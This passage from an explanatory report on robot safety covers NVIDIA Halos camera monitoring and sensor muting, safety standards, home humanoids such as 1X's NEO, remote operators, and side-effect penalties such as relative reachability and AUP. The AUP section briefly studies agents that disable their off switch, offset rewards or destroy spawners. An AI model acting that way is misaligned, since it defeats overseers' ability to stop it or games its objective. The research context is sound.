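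3. Another component combines the events from different cameras. It discards those that arrive too late or fall below a confidence threshold.
4. A decision unit on the safety island follows a fixed set of rules. It can stop the robot, change its speed or switch off some of its onboard safety sensing for a while.

If the monitor raises an alert, the decision unit returns to a safe state in which the robot's own safety functions are active. The neural network therefore does not have to work in all conditions, as long as the monitor detects when they have changed too much. A dark warehouse or a camera covered in steam should be easier to detect than one worker in unfamiliar clothing in an otherwise normal image, where the detector could miss the worker without the monitor raising an alert.

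A high confidence threshold makes the system more cautious if it applies to "the area is clear" events, but more likely to ignore a real person if it applies to "a person has entered" events. NVIDIA does not specify which kind of event the threshold applies to, and lets developers change the logic. Discarding late events could also cause the system to miss a person, unless the decision unit treats a lack of recent information as a reason to stop.

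The isolated safety island can still act if the AI software crashes or a chip develops a fault. It does not protect against a vision system that works as built but fails to recognise a kneeling worker. In that case, the decision unit correctly applies its rules to the wrong information. The SIL 3 rating therefore does not measure how often Halos fails to detect people.

That rate would be hard to establish. Suppose ten people an hour come close enough to a robot to require a response. To stay within the upper limit of PLd, the detector may miss at most one person in ten million. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30 million encounters without a miss, and they would have to resemble the encounters at the customer's site. The detector gets many images of each person, which helps, but if it misses someone in one image, it is more likely to miss them in the next. Neither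 NVIDIA's description of Halos nor Agility's account of Digit gives a miss rate.

### Switching off a forklift's own sensors

The most contentious part of the design is muting, which means automatically suspending a safety function for a limited time. Factories already use simple forms of it. For instance, a light curtain may let a pallet through on a conveyor but stop the line for a person.

NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift loading a lorry trailer. Inside the trailer, its onboard sensors can misidentify the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. The building's cameras cover the loading area and the trailer entrance. While the forklift is inside and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the decision unit mutes the onboard safety system and the forklift works at full speed. As soon as the cameras detect someone entering, the decision unit switches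 the onboard system back on.

Adding cameras is usually safer if they can only cause extra stops. Suppose the cameras and the forklift's own sensors each miss one person in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can stop the forklift, only one person in a million goes undetected. During muting, the forklift ignores its own sensors, so only the cameras protect people and one person in 1,000 goes undetected. If the cameras missed a worker entering the trailer, that worker could be in front of the forklift while its sensors are muted.

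NVIDIA concludes that "safety and productivity are no longer in tension", which goes further than its example supports, because the forklift gains speed by having one layer of protection inactive. That may still be better if warehouse staff would otherwise mute the sensors without camera monitoring, but NVIDIA provides no accident or detection rates for either arrangement.

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected the trailer example as a safety concept, which is an earlier stage than certifying a finished system in a particular warehouse. NVIDIA also runs a laboratory that inspects how customers have built Halos into their products. NVIDIA says in a separate announcement that a US accreditation body has confirmed the laboratory's competence and impartiality. Because the laboratory inspects products that contain NVIDIA's own technology, an outside company has to issue the final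 certificate. Agility was still using the laboratory to prepare Digit for that certification when NVIDIA described the arrangement.

### Whether AI should ever hold this role

Michael Bearman takes the opposite position in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). He accepts that AI can make a warehouse more productive but does not want it responsible for people's safety. On this view, a robot may use AI to navigate, as long as a separate system without AI decides when the robot must stop.

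Such a rule makes sense because engineers can test for each of the few known ways a relay can fail, while a neural network can fail on a combination of posture, clothing and lighting that nobody thought to test. Every robot with the same network may fail in the same way, so a second copy gives little protection. Retraining can fix one error and introduce another, so earlier test results no longer apply to the retrained detector. A laser scanner has none of these problems, and it responds to a person in an unfamiliar vest as it does to anyone else.

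Many safety scanners scan a single flat plane near the floor, so they detect ankles but miss an arm reaching in above. A robot that stops for every nearby object also cannot take a bin off a rack. Under a rule that AI can never contribute to a safety function, humanoids might have to stay behind fences. Supporters of the rule may find that acceptable, since a fenced robot still does useful work.

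Agility argues that developers can manage the risk. In its contribution to a planned standard on AI in safety systems, it wants them to measure a model's performance, including how well it detects its own failures, and to monitor it after deployment for new conditions and gradual declines in performance. This would help with outdated tests, but monitoring finds some failures only after they happen, and on a factory floor the first evidence that the model failed to detect someone could be an injury.

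A learned detector is easiest to accept when it can only make the robot more cautious, because a person it misses is no worse off than they would be without it. It needs far stronger evidence if it replaces another sensor or can mute one. For Digit 5, the evidence needed depends largely on whether any sensor without AI would also stop the robot for a person. The public descriptions mention an independent safety controller, but if that controller's only information about people comes from the learned detector, it will not stop for someone the detector misses.

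### Where the rules stand

Two kinds of rule apply to these robots. Standards are technical documents that companies usually follow voluntarily, though customers, insurers and courts may expect them to. Laws are binding but often leave the technical detail to standards. In early December 2026, the main ones for humanoids and AI-based safety functions stood as follows:

| Rule | Subject | Position |
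|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and the installations around them | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | In development |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in functional safety | In development |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the European Union | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| China's first six humanoid standards | Capabilities and simulation testing of humanoids | In force from 1 April 2027 |

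ISO 10218 is the basic safety standard for industrial robots, and the 2025 edition was its first major revision since 2011. The new edition states functional-safety requirements more explicitly and incorporates the rules of ISO/TS 15066 on sharing a workspace, including the separation distance. It also treats collaboration as a property of the application rather than of the robot, because a light arm that is harmless when holding a sponge may be dangerous when holding a knife. Wise told Tech Briefs that existing standards did not cover the safety of humanoids.

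ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap for robots that fall over without power. In July 2025 Automation World expected the work to take up to four years. According to a guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), none of five planned ISO documents on humanoids and other legged robots had been published as of September 2026, and ISO 25785-1 had no announced publication date.

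ISO/IEC TS 22440 will cover the use of AI in safety functions. Until it appears, developers can use the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which offers guidance rather than requirements. NVIDIA leads the work on TS 22440, and Agility contributes to it and helps lead the US work on ISO 25785-1. These companies know the technical problems well, but they also have products that the finished documents could benefit or restrict.

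Recent delays to parts of the EU's AI Act do not postpone the EU Machinery Regulation, according to Le Fil Robotique. The regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive and deals directly with learned safety functions. If a safety component uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must have an independent body assess it. The phrase clearly covers a detector that keeps learning at work. It is debatable whether it also covers a detector that the maker trained and then froze, as robot makers usually do.

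Manufacturers normally show that they comply with EU machinery law by following an approved standard. No standard yet fully covers a humanoid walking around a factory, so its maker has to show compliance using a risk assessment and whichever existing standards apply. Different standards may apply to the same humanoid on a production line and in a service job, so Le Fil Robotique advises buyers to define the robot's exact use before they talk to a supplier.

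China's standards focus more on what a humanoid can do. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) lists several of their minimum requirements. A humanoid should walk at 1 m/s or faster on flat ground without a load, update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second, and grasp a rigid object with one arm in at least 90% of attempts. One of the six documents specifies a simulation platform so different companies can run the same tests.

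The newspaper's main protection for people is a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s near them, about half the pace of a stroll. Moving this slowly reduces both the force of a collision and the stopping distance. But at that speed the wheeled robot in the earlier example still needed 0.88 m to stop, and a humanoid that has to sit down before it can safely lose power would probably need more.

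## Inherently safe design and remote operators in the home

Factory safety measures depend on conditions that homes lack. Families will not fence off the kitchen while a robot washes the dishes. When the humanoid maker 1X turned from workplaces to homes, The Robot Report noted that people at home, unlike warehouse staff, have no safety training. Toddlers ignore floor markings, and the layout changes daily. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) mentions a cat asleep on a keyboard, a sock under the sofa and cups moved to another cupboard the night before.

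Separation also takes more room than most homes have. The wheeled robot in the earlier example had to stop 1.40 m from an adult walking towards it. For a child running at 3 m/s, the same formula gives 2.10 m, which is more than the free floor in many kitchens. A robot that stopped whenever anyone came that close would rarely finish clearing a table and could not hand anyone a glass.

### Energy and moving mass

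Inherently safe design means making the machine too light, soft, slow or weak to do serious harm, whatever commands its software sends. General machinery standards put it ahead of guards and warnings because it still protects people when a sensor fails.

The energy of a moving arm is

E = ½mv²

where v is its speed and m is the mass that a person would feel at the point of contact. At 1.5 m/s, an arm that acts like a 2 kg mass carries 2.25 joules, and one that acts like a 10 kg mass carries 11.25. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the light arm would match the heavy one at only 3.4 m/s.

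The motors add to the mass a person feels. If a motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, the gearbox multiplies the rotor's inertia at the joint by 100², or 10,000. A rotor with an inertia of 0.00002 kg·m² then acts like an extra 0.8 kg at a hand half a metre away. With a 10-to-1 gearbox, it would add 8 grams. Designers who want a gentle arm therefore look for motors strong enough to need little gearing.

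### Robot vacuums

People have bought more robot vacuums than any other kind of household robot. Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, compares tens of millions of vacuums shipped with roughly 7,000 humanoids in industrial and professional service in 2025, a count that excludes humanoids in private homes.

A typical robot vacuum weighs about 4 kg and moves at about 0.3 m/s, so it has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy. Its front bumper is a loose shell over switches. When the shell hits a chair leg or an ankle, a switch closes and the robot backs away. Cliff sensors on the underside shine infrared light at the floor, and the robot stops when the reflection disappears at the edge of a step. These sensors matter because a fall down a 2.6 m flight of stairs would release about 100 joules.

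Some newer vacuums also use cameras and learned models to recognise cables or pet mess. If the model makes a mistake, the vacuum may dirty the carpet, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone because it is slow and light. It is safe largely because it can do so little. It can't open an oven or pick up a knife, whereas a humanoid must be able to do some tasks like these to be worth buying.

### NEO's body

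1X's NEO is the clearest attempt to make a capable humanoid inherently safe. It is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg, about half as much as its competitors, according to Computerra. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's launch announcement, describes motors with very high torque for their weight that move the limbs by pulling on tendons. 1X's specification sheet also lists a soft polymer lattice around the whole body and covers over the joints. The covers keep a child from trapping a finger in an elbow, but the robot's hand can still close on one.

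The speeds on the same sheet make NEO look less gentle. The table combines them with the earlier examples. The arm masses are illustrative, because the sheet doesn't give the effective mass of NEO's arm in a collision.

| What is moving | Mass | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 J |
| Light arm | 2 kg | 1.5 m/s | 2.3 J |
| Heavy arm | 10 kg | 1.5 m/s | 11 J |
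| NEO walking | 30 kg | 1.4 m/s | 29 J |
| Light arm at NEO's top hand speed | 2 kg | 8.0 m/s | 64 J |
| NEO at its top running speed | 30 kg | 6.2 m/s | 577 J |

Fortune (2025) described NEO as slow-moving, and 1X may well cap its speed indoors. If software sets that cap, a software fault could remove it, but NEO's low weight and padding would still protect people.

### What a Head Injury Criterion below 250 means

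1X's main injury figure is a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) below 250. Car-safety engineers use HIC to estimate how dangerous a blow to the head is. A crash dummy records the acceleration of its head, and software finds the stretch of time that gives the highest value of

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) · ā^2.5

Here t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of the stretch in seconds, and ā is the average acceleration between them, in multiples of gravity. The common version, HIC15, limits the stretch to 15 milliseconds.

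The formula shows why a light arm and a soft cover both help. Suppose that an arm moving at 8 m/s hits a 4.5 kg head that is free to move, pushes it steadily and ends up travelling along with it. The result depends on the arm's mass and on how long the push lasts:

| Arm | Hard surface, 5 ms | Soft surface, 10 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 89 | 32 |
| 10 kg | 671 | 237 |

Doubling the length of the push cuts HIC by almost two-thirds. In this idealised case, even the heavy arm would be below 250 with enough padding.

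A value of 250 is low by car-crash standards. US rules allow up to 700 for adult dummies and 390 for a dummy the size of a one-year-old. According to one risk curve from crash research, an adult's chance of a skull fracture is about 4% at 250 and about 31% at 700. So if NEO stays below 250 in a collision, a serious head injury from that blow is unlikely but possible.

HIC covers only the head. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, crashed a car into a rigid barrier at 25 mph (40 km/h) with two dummies the size of small women. Their HIC15 values were 32 and 66, far below NEO's figure, yet the force along the driver dummy's thigh bone reached 4,300 newtons. In a similar NHTSA test, the driver dummy's HIC15 was 84, but its chest was compressed by up to 70 mm. For this reason, the test manual from Euro NCAP (2025), the European car-safety programme, has separate criteria for the neck, shoulders,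 chest, abdomen and legs. HIC also doesn't cover cuts, burns or a finger in the eye.

1X does not explain in the specification sheet how it arrived at the figure, including which part of NEO struck the head, how fast that part was moving, whether the dummy represented an adult or a child, and whether the head could move away. If the test used a hand moving at walking pace, we could infer little from it about a hand moving at 8 m/s.

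### Stairs, a hot pan and a 70 kg lift

NEO can climb and descend stairs, according to humanoid.guide's *1X NEO*, and Fortune reported that it sometimes falls over. If it fell from the top of a 2.6 m flight, it would release about 1,000 joules by the time it lay at the bottom, nearly as much as the much heavier Digit releases when it falls on level ground. The steps would absorb part of that energy and the padding would soften each blow. But the robot could come to rest on the chest of a two-year-old at the foot of the stairs, who would weigh about 12 kg. The HIC figure would cover such an accident only if 1X had tested falls, and even then it would not account for the robot's weight on the child's chest.

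An emergency stop would not help, because a two-legged robot that loses power on the stairs falls down them. A software rule could keep NEO off the stairs, but it is not inherently safe design because, unlike a locked stair gate, it depends on the robot correctly tracking its location.

The robot's kinetic energy hardly matters when it is near a hot pan. A litre of boiling water holds about 264,000 joules more heat than it would at body temperature, while NEO at walking pace has 29 joules of kinetic energy. A gentle nudge to a pan handle could scald a child badly. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports 1X chief executive Bernt Børnich's statement that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. A hand with 22 joints could grip a hot handle, so the restriction presumably lies in software or in the operators' instructions. If so,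 it works only if something recognises that the pan is hot, which is a problem for models that judge household hazards. It also doesn't stop the robot from knocking a pan accidentally.

NEO's strength is the hardest feature to reconcile with the definition. On its specification sheet, NEO is rated to lift 154 lb (70 kg), which takes about 685 newtons. ISO/TS 15066 suggests a limit of 140 newtons for steady pressure on an adult worker's chest. The lifting figure may assume that the legs and back bear most of the load. Each arm's rated payload is 18 lb, or only about 80 newtons, but two arms pressing together could still exceed the limit. A slow squeeze barely accelerates the head, so its HIC would be close to zero.

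A robot can therefore have low inertia without low strength, as NEO does. According to the sheet, its motors control torque to within 2%, which would let software limit force precisely. That protects people as long as the software commands the right force. Heavy loads are a separate danger. NEO can carry 55 lb (25 kg), and a load of that weight dropped from one metre would land with about 245 joules of energy.

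### How many home humanoids there are and what they do alone

In May 2026, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that NEO was in full production, with the first deliveries to private customers due by the end of the year. The factory can build 10,000 robots in its first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. NEO is on sale, but as of early December no public document confirms that deliveries have begun, gives the number delivered, or reports on the robot's safety in customers' homes.

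It is equally unclear how much NEO can do without help. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in 2025, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled every task. Børnich said then that it would do most household jobs by itself when it shipped. 1X has since announced that NEO can generate its own actions in "countless scenarios", but gave no success rate. In October 2026, Computerra still described an operator doing the difficult chores. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, likewise thought that NEO's touch-sensitive hands still lacked reliable autonomy.

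Better figures exist for Memo, a wheeled home robot from the US company Sunday. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Sunday trained it on about 10 million recordings of household routines, made by people wearing a sensor glove. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Memo worked in 20 unfamiliar homes in the autumn of 2026. Over several weeks it did 121 laundry-folding jobs, handled 1,860 garments and had no hardware failures. It ran without remote control for 99.8% of the working time.

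That percentage measures operators' time rather than danger. A quick intervention that saved someone from injury would hardly change it. If each job took half an hour, the operators' share would total about seven minutes, and since the average intervention lasted less than three minutes, there would have been at least three interventions. Folding is also among the safest chores, and even if nobody was hurt, 121 jobs are too few to rule out an injury rate of 2.4% per job.

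Other robots have attempted a wider range of chores with less success. Hart reports that Helix 2.5, the model that controls Figure AI's humanoid, completed 56% of its tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. Its success rate was 67% for making beds but only 40% for tidying toys. Gatsby, a San Francisco company, has sold apartment cleaning by humanoid since May for $150 a visit. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes the setting as cluttered and unpredictable. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that some experts expect wide adoption to take years.

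### The remote operator as a safety measure

When NEO doesn't know a chore, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee takes control or supervises. These sessions supply training data, but their immediate benefit is human judgement. An operator knows that a steaming pan is hot and that a child's toy on the stairs means a child may be nearby.

This protection reduces privacy. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that the operator, at 1X's headquarters in California, sees and hears the home through the robot. According to Computerra, operators may connect only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time, and a ring on the robot's head glows during a session. Owners can blur people in the picture and close off rooms. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says that it does not sell the data and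 that customers can opt out of helping to improve NEO.

Some of these settings could make the operator less useful as a safeguard, because it is harder to tell whether a blurred child is watching the robot or reaching for the pan. Closing off rooms, which 1X presents as a privacy feature according to The Robot Report, can instead make the home safer. If the owner can also close off the staircase, a fall is less likely.

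Delay limits what the operator can prevent, as it did during π∗0.6's practice, and a remote connection adds more delay. If the video and the command together take 0.15 s to travel and the operator takes 0.25 s to react, a hand moving at 1 m/s covers 40 cm before the operator can intervene. At 8 m/s it covers 3.2 m, so a sudden jerk of the arm has to be harmless by design.

Operators also work without a sense of touch. Road to VR compares the job to pouring wine with numb hands, because an ordinary headset and its controllers don't convey whether a surface is soft or fragile. NEO's fingers can sense pressure, so the robot may have information about its grip that the operator lacks.

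Remote operators need to stay alert, which people are bad at doing through long, repetitive work. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train a robot. Operators are also expensive. If 10,000 NEOs each had one supervised hour a day, 1X would need 1,250 operators on eight-hour shifts. Giving each operator several robots would reduce the expense, but someone looking at one kitchen can't see what is happening in another.

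Operator sessions take place by appointment, so nobody may be watching for the rest of the day. Unlike a safety-rated stop, a booked operator is not always on and has no known failure rate. The remote connection also creates a new hazard. 1X invites owners, in its specification sheet, to pilot NEO from anywhere in the world, which could put an untrained person in charge of a robot beside somebody else's child. TechRadar raises the possibility that an intruder could use the connection to ransack the house. The protection that still works against a careless or malicious operator is again the robot's light, padded body.

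### What ISO 13482 covers

The international standard closest to these robots is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers three types of personal care robots: mobile servant robots, which do chores or fetch things; robots that assist a person's movements; and robots that carry people. It requires the same kind of hazard analysis as in a factory, with inherently safe design as the first remedy. It mainly addresses harm to people but can also cover harm to pets and property, which the industrial standards largely omit.

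The standard sets no single collision limit, such as a maximum head injury criterion (HIC) value, so a company that follows it must still decide how hard a robot may bump into a young child. It does not cover toys, medical devices or industrial robots, and the 2014 edition also excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. NEO's listed top running speed is 22.3 km/h, and the safety entries on its specification sheet do not mention the standard.

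## Side-effect avoidance: penalising changes nobody asked for

A light, soft body protects people from a home robot, but it does little to protect a vase in the robot's path. Breaking the vase is the standard example of a side effect. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room has no reason to avoid the vase.

Penalising each kind of damage separately would require a designer to spell out every constraint, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, calls "labor-intensive and brittle". Amodei and colleagues instead proposed penalising change in general, or limiting how much is allowed. They expected this to help because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to make things worse than better.

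At each step, the robot receives its task reward minus a penalty for how much the world differs from a baseline state. The designer has to choose the baseline and how to measure the difference.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the room when the robot started. This works only if nothing else changes the room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so with two of the three distance measures they tried, the robot took the dish off the belt to keep the customer from eating it.

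An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had never moved. The customer eats the sushi in that comparison too, so the robot gains nothing by interfering. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so after collecting its reward, the robot can remove the difference from the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting.

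*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the robot has rescued the vase, the baseline includes an intact vase, so the robot gains nothing by breaking it. To catch delayed harm, such as placing a vase on a belt that will drop it later, the software predicts what would happen after each choice if the robot then stayed idle.

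### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure distance by what the robot can no longer bring about. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the robot can certainly get there, and designers can make it shrink with the number of steps needed. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states s:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose a robot can stand in ten places and the room has one vase, either intact or broken, which makes 20 possible states. If we ignore travel time, the robot can reach all 20 while the vase is intact but only ten after breaking it. Breaking the vase puts half the states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Driving around incurs no penalty because the robot can always drive back.

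A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. After breaking the first, the robot has no reason to avoid breaking the others. Relative reachability penalises further damage, but in this example each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the second adds only 0.25 to the penalty and the fifth about 0.03. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value.

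The exact calculation also requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other. With ten places and ten vases there are 10,240 states and about 105 million pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld, a tiny simulated world made of squares.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the list of states with a handful of auxiliary goals. The robot does not pursue these goals, but the software tracks how well it could. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward as

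R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ/n) Σ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,no-op)|

Here R is the task reward and n is the number of auxiliary goals. Q_i(s,a) is the total reward the robot could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The no-op is doing nothing for one step, and λ scales the penalty.

Suppose the three auxiliary goals are arranging flowers in the vase, dusting a shelf and closing a window. If we treat each route as a single action and set λ to 5, the results are:

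| Choice | Task reward | Shift in the three values | Penalty | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through the vase | 1.0 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Detour around it | 0.8 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the detour for any λ between 0.75 and 24, although nobody told it that breaking vases is bad. With a smaller λ it breaks the vase, and with a larger one it does nothing. The useful range can be much narrower. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that a designer who lowers λ in steps may go straight from a robot that does nothing to one that does damage.

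Adding 27 goals unrelated to the vase would spread the same shift over 30 goals. The shortcut would then score 0.85 and the detour 0.78, so the robot would break the vase. AUP therefore relies on real damage affecting many goals at once. Turner and colleagues argue that it usually does, since spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. In one of their gridworlds, five randomly generated goals were enough.

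The formula penalises gains in the auxiliary values as well as losses, to discourage the robot from disabling its off switch. A robot that is switched off cannot achieve any of its goals, so disabling the switch raises all the values, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds in 2019, using planners that had a perfect model of each world:

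| Behaviour to avoid | Ordinary RL | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

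The comparison favours AUP, because relative reachability used the older inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their design choices. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without the perfect model, failed the off-switch test.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby carry no points, and the benchmark measures how much the agent disturbs them compared with what would have happened without it. Agents trained with PPO learned their tasks within two million steps but kept wrecking green patterns.

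Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Large penalties stopped the agents from finishing anything. In levels with "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random, the penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners, much as the sushi robot stopped the customer from eating.

In 2020 Turner and colleagues trained AUP on four SafeLife tasks, with a single auxiliary goal that the software generated from random exploration:

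| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Task reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns among spawners | 39% | 111% |

AUP thus reduced side effects without any information that green cells mattered, usually with little loss in task performance. In the second and third tasks, however, the simple penalty prevented more damage than AUP but earned less reward. Most of these results come from the same levels the agents had trained on. Adding auxiliary goals made the results worse in SafeLife, although it had helped in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

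Researchers hoped penalising side effects would help with robots trained in simulation, but there appears to be no published trial of AUP or relative reachability on a physical robot. Both therefore stay in the simulation-only grade, below safe exploration and constrained RL.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) simulates teams of robots moving shelves and penalises them based on the size of the shelf and how many robots are carrying shelves in the same corridor. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a robot learns how bad each side effect is by asking people about the situations where their answers would be most useful.

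### Omelettes, boiling pans and open doors

Some tasks require a large change. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid it, whereas a penalty allows it if the reward is high enough. But the designer has to use the same λ to protect the vase. If the omelette earns 1.0 and shifts each of the three auxiliary values by 1.5, the robot will cook only if λ is below 0.67, and with λ that low it takes the shortcut through the vase. The designer could raise the reward for the omelette, but the robot would then accept more damage whenever it saw no other way to finish cooking.

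The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The controller would choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people care about, but then they must again specify values by hand.

Doing nothing is not always safe, either. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a self-driving car with a stepwise baseline might select letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive action. The baseline can also hide harm. Krakovna and colleagues note that if doing nothing on a winding road leads to a crash, the car gets no penalty for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A two-legged robot has a similar problem if "doing nothing" means sending no commands to its motors.

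Suppose a pan starts to boil over while a robot loads the dishwasher. The robot incurs no penalty for ignoring it. AUP may penalise turning off the hob, because that changes what would otherwise have happened. Penalising such changes keeps a robot from taking someone's sushi, but it also discourages the robot from helping unasked. Relative reachability would not penalise turning off the hob, but it would not reward it either.

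Undoing is harder still to handle, because some of it is desirable. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, or the wind may knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. With the inaction baseline, it has a reason to close the door but also to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Similarly, a bin robot should put back a box that it moved out of the way, but leave the bin on the conveyor. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers need a baseline that separates a task's intended consequences from the steps taken to achieve it, and that none yet exists.

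### Why deployed robots do without these penalties

A more immediate obstacle for robot developers is learning the auxiliary values from camera images. SafeLife gives its agents a clean grid, while a robot's camera images contain glare, shadows and half-hidden objects. Errors in the values add up rather than cancel out, because the formula takes absolute differences. If each of the three differences is wrong by 0.01 on average, the robot loses 0.05 points for a harmless step at λ = 5. After 100 such steps it has lost 5 points on a job worth 1, whereas it would lose none by standing still.

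The SafeLife agents also moved at random for 100,000 steps and then spent a million more learning the auxiliary value. At ten actions a second, a real robot would need almost three hours of random movement and another 28 hours of practice before the penalty took effect. This training could be done in simulation, but only if the simulator contained the objects the robot might later damage and modelled how they break.

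Most warehouse robots need a general penalty less because designers know roughly what to protect: people, racks, goods and other robots. Robot learning often uses short lists like this. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026), for example, penalises a robot arm 3.0 for hitting itself or the ground and 1.5 for hitting other objects, and adds penalties for tilting its load or leaving its workspace. A collision filter can also protect unlisted things, as it did on Google's waste sorters.

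Imitation is another alternative, since people demonstrating a task normally steer around the vase. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) partly tested whether policies copy this caution. They trained three VLAs on 16,000 simulated demonstrations, which came from collision-avoiding planning software rather than from people. In cluttered scenes, the trained policies still moved or tilted objects they should have left alone in 27% to 37% of attempts.

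On 12 of the tasks, π0.5 completed 38% of cluttered attempts without a collision when all its demonstrations took place in cluttered scenes, but only 16% when they all took place in tidy ones. In longer tasks, the extra collisions came almost entirely from failed attempts, perhaps because the robot had drifted into situations that no demonstration covered. Robots therefore do learn some care by imitation, but mainly in situations like those in the demonstrations.

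Developers may not notice the remaining damage. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise household benchmarks that score only where objects end up, not what happened on the way. *OopsieVerse* (2026) instead measures damage in 32 simulated task set-ups, most of which offer a shortcut that could cause damage, such as slamming a door.

### Whether the list stays short in a home

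Defenders of a general penalty can reply that a short list works only where somebody controls the surroundings. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can stay clear of the pitcher and still drag it off the table. Listing pitchers would not help if the robot checked only for collisions with its arm.

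Lists can also grow with experience, but often only after something has gone wrong. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an AI agent that programs real robots turned its mistakes into rules. After one robot swung the back of its base into a cabinet, the agent began each move by checking the area the base would sweep. After an arm's elbow hit a camera, it avoided unusual arm postures. Learning this way is reasonable when the robot might bump a cabinet, but a family would not want it to learn by breaking an heirloom or hurting a toddler.

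The lamp example supports the defenders' complaint about lists more than their remedy. With AUP, the designer would not have to list the pitcher, but AUP could penalise the pull only if the learned values reflected that moving the lamp would break the pitcher. That requires knowing what a snagged cord does, which is one reason researchers have turned to models that use common knowledge to assess consequences.

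## Semantic safety: robots that judge whether an instruction is safe

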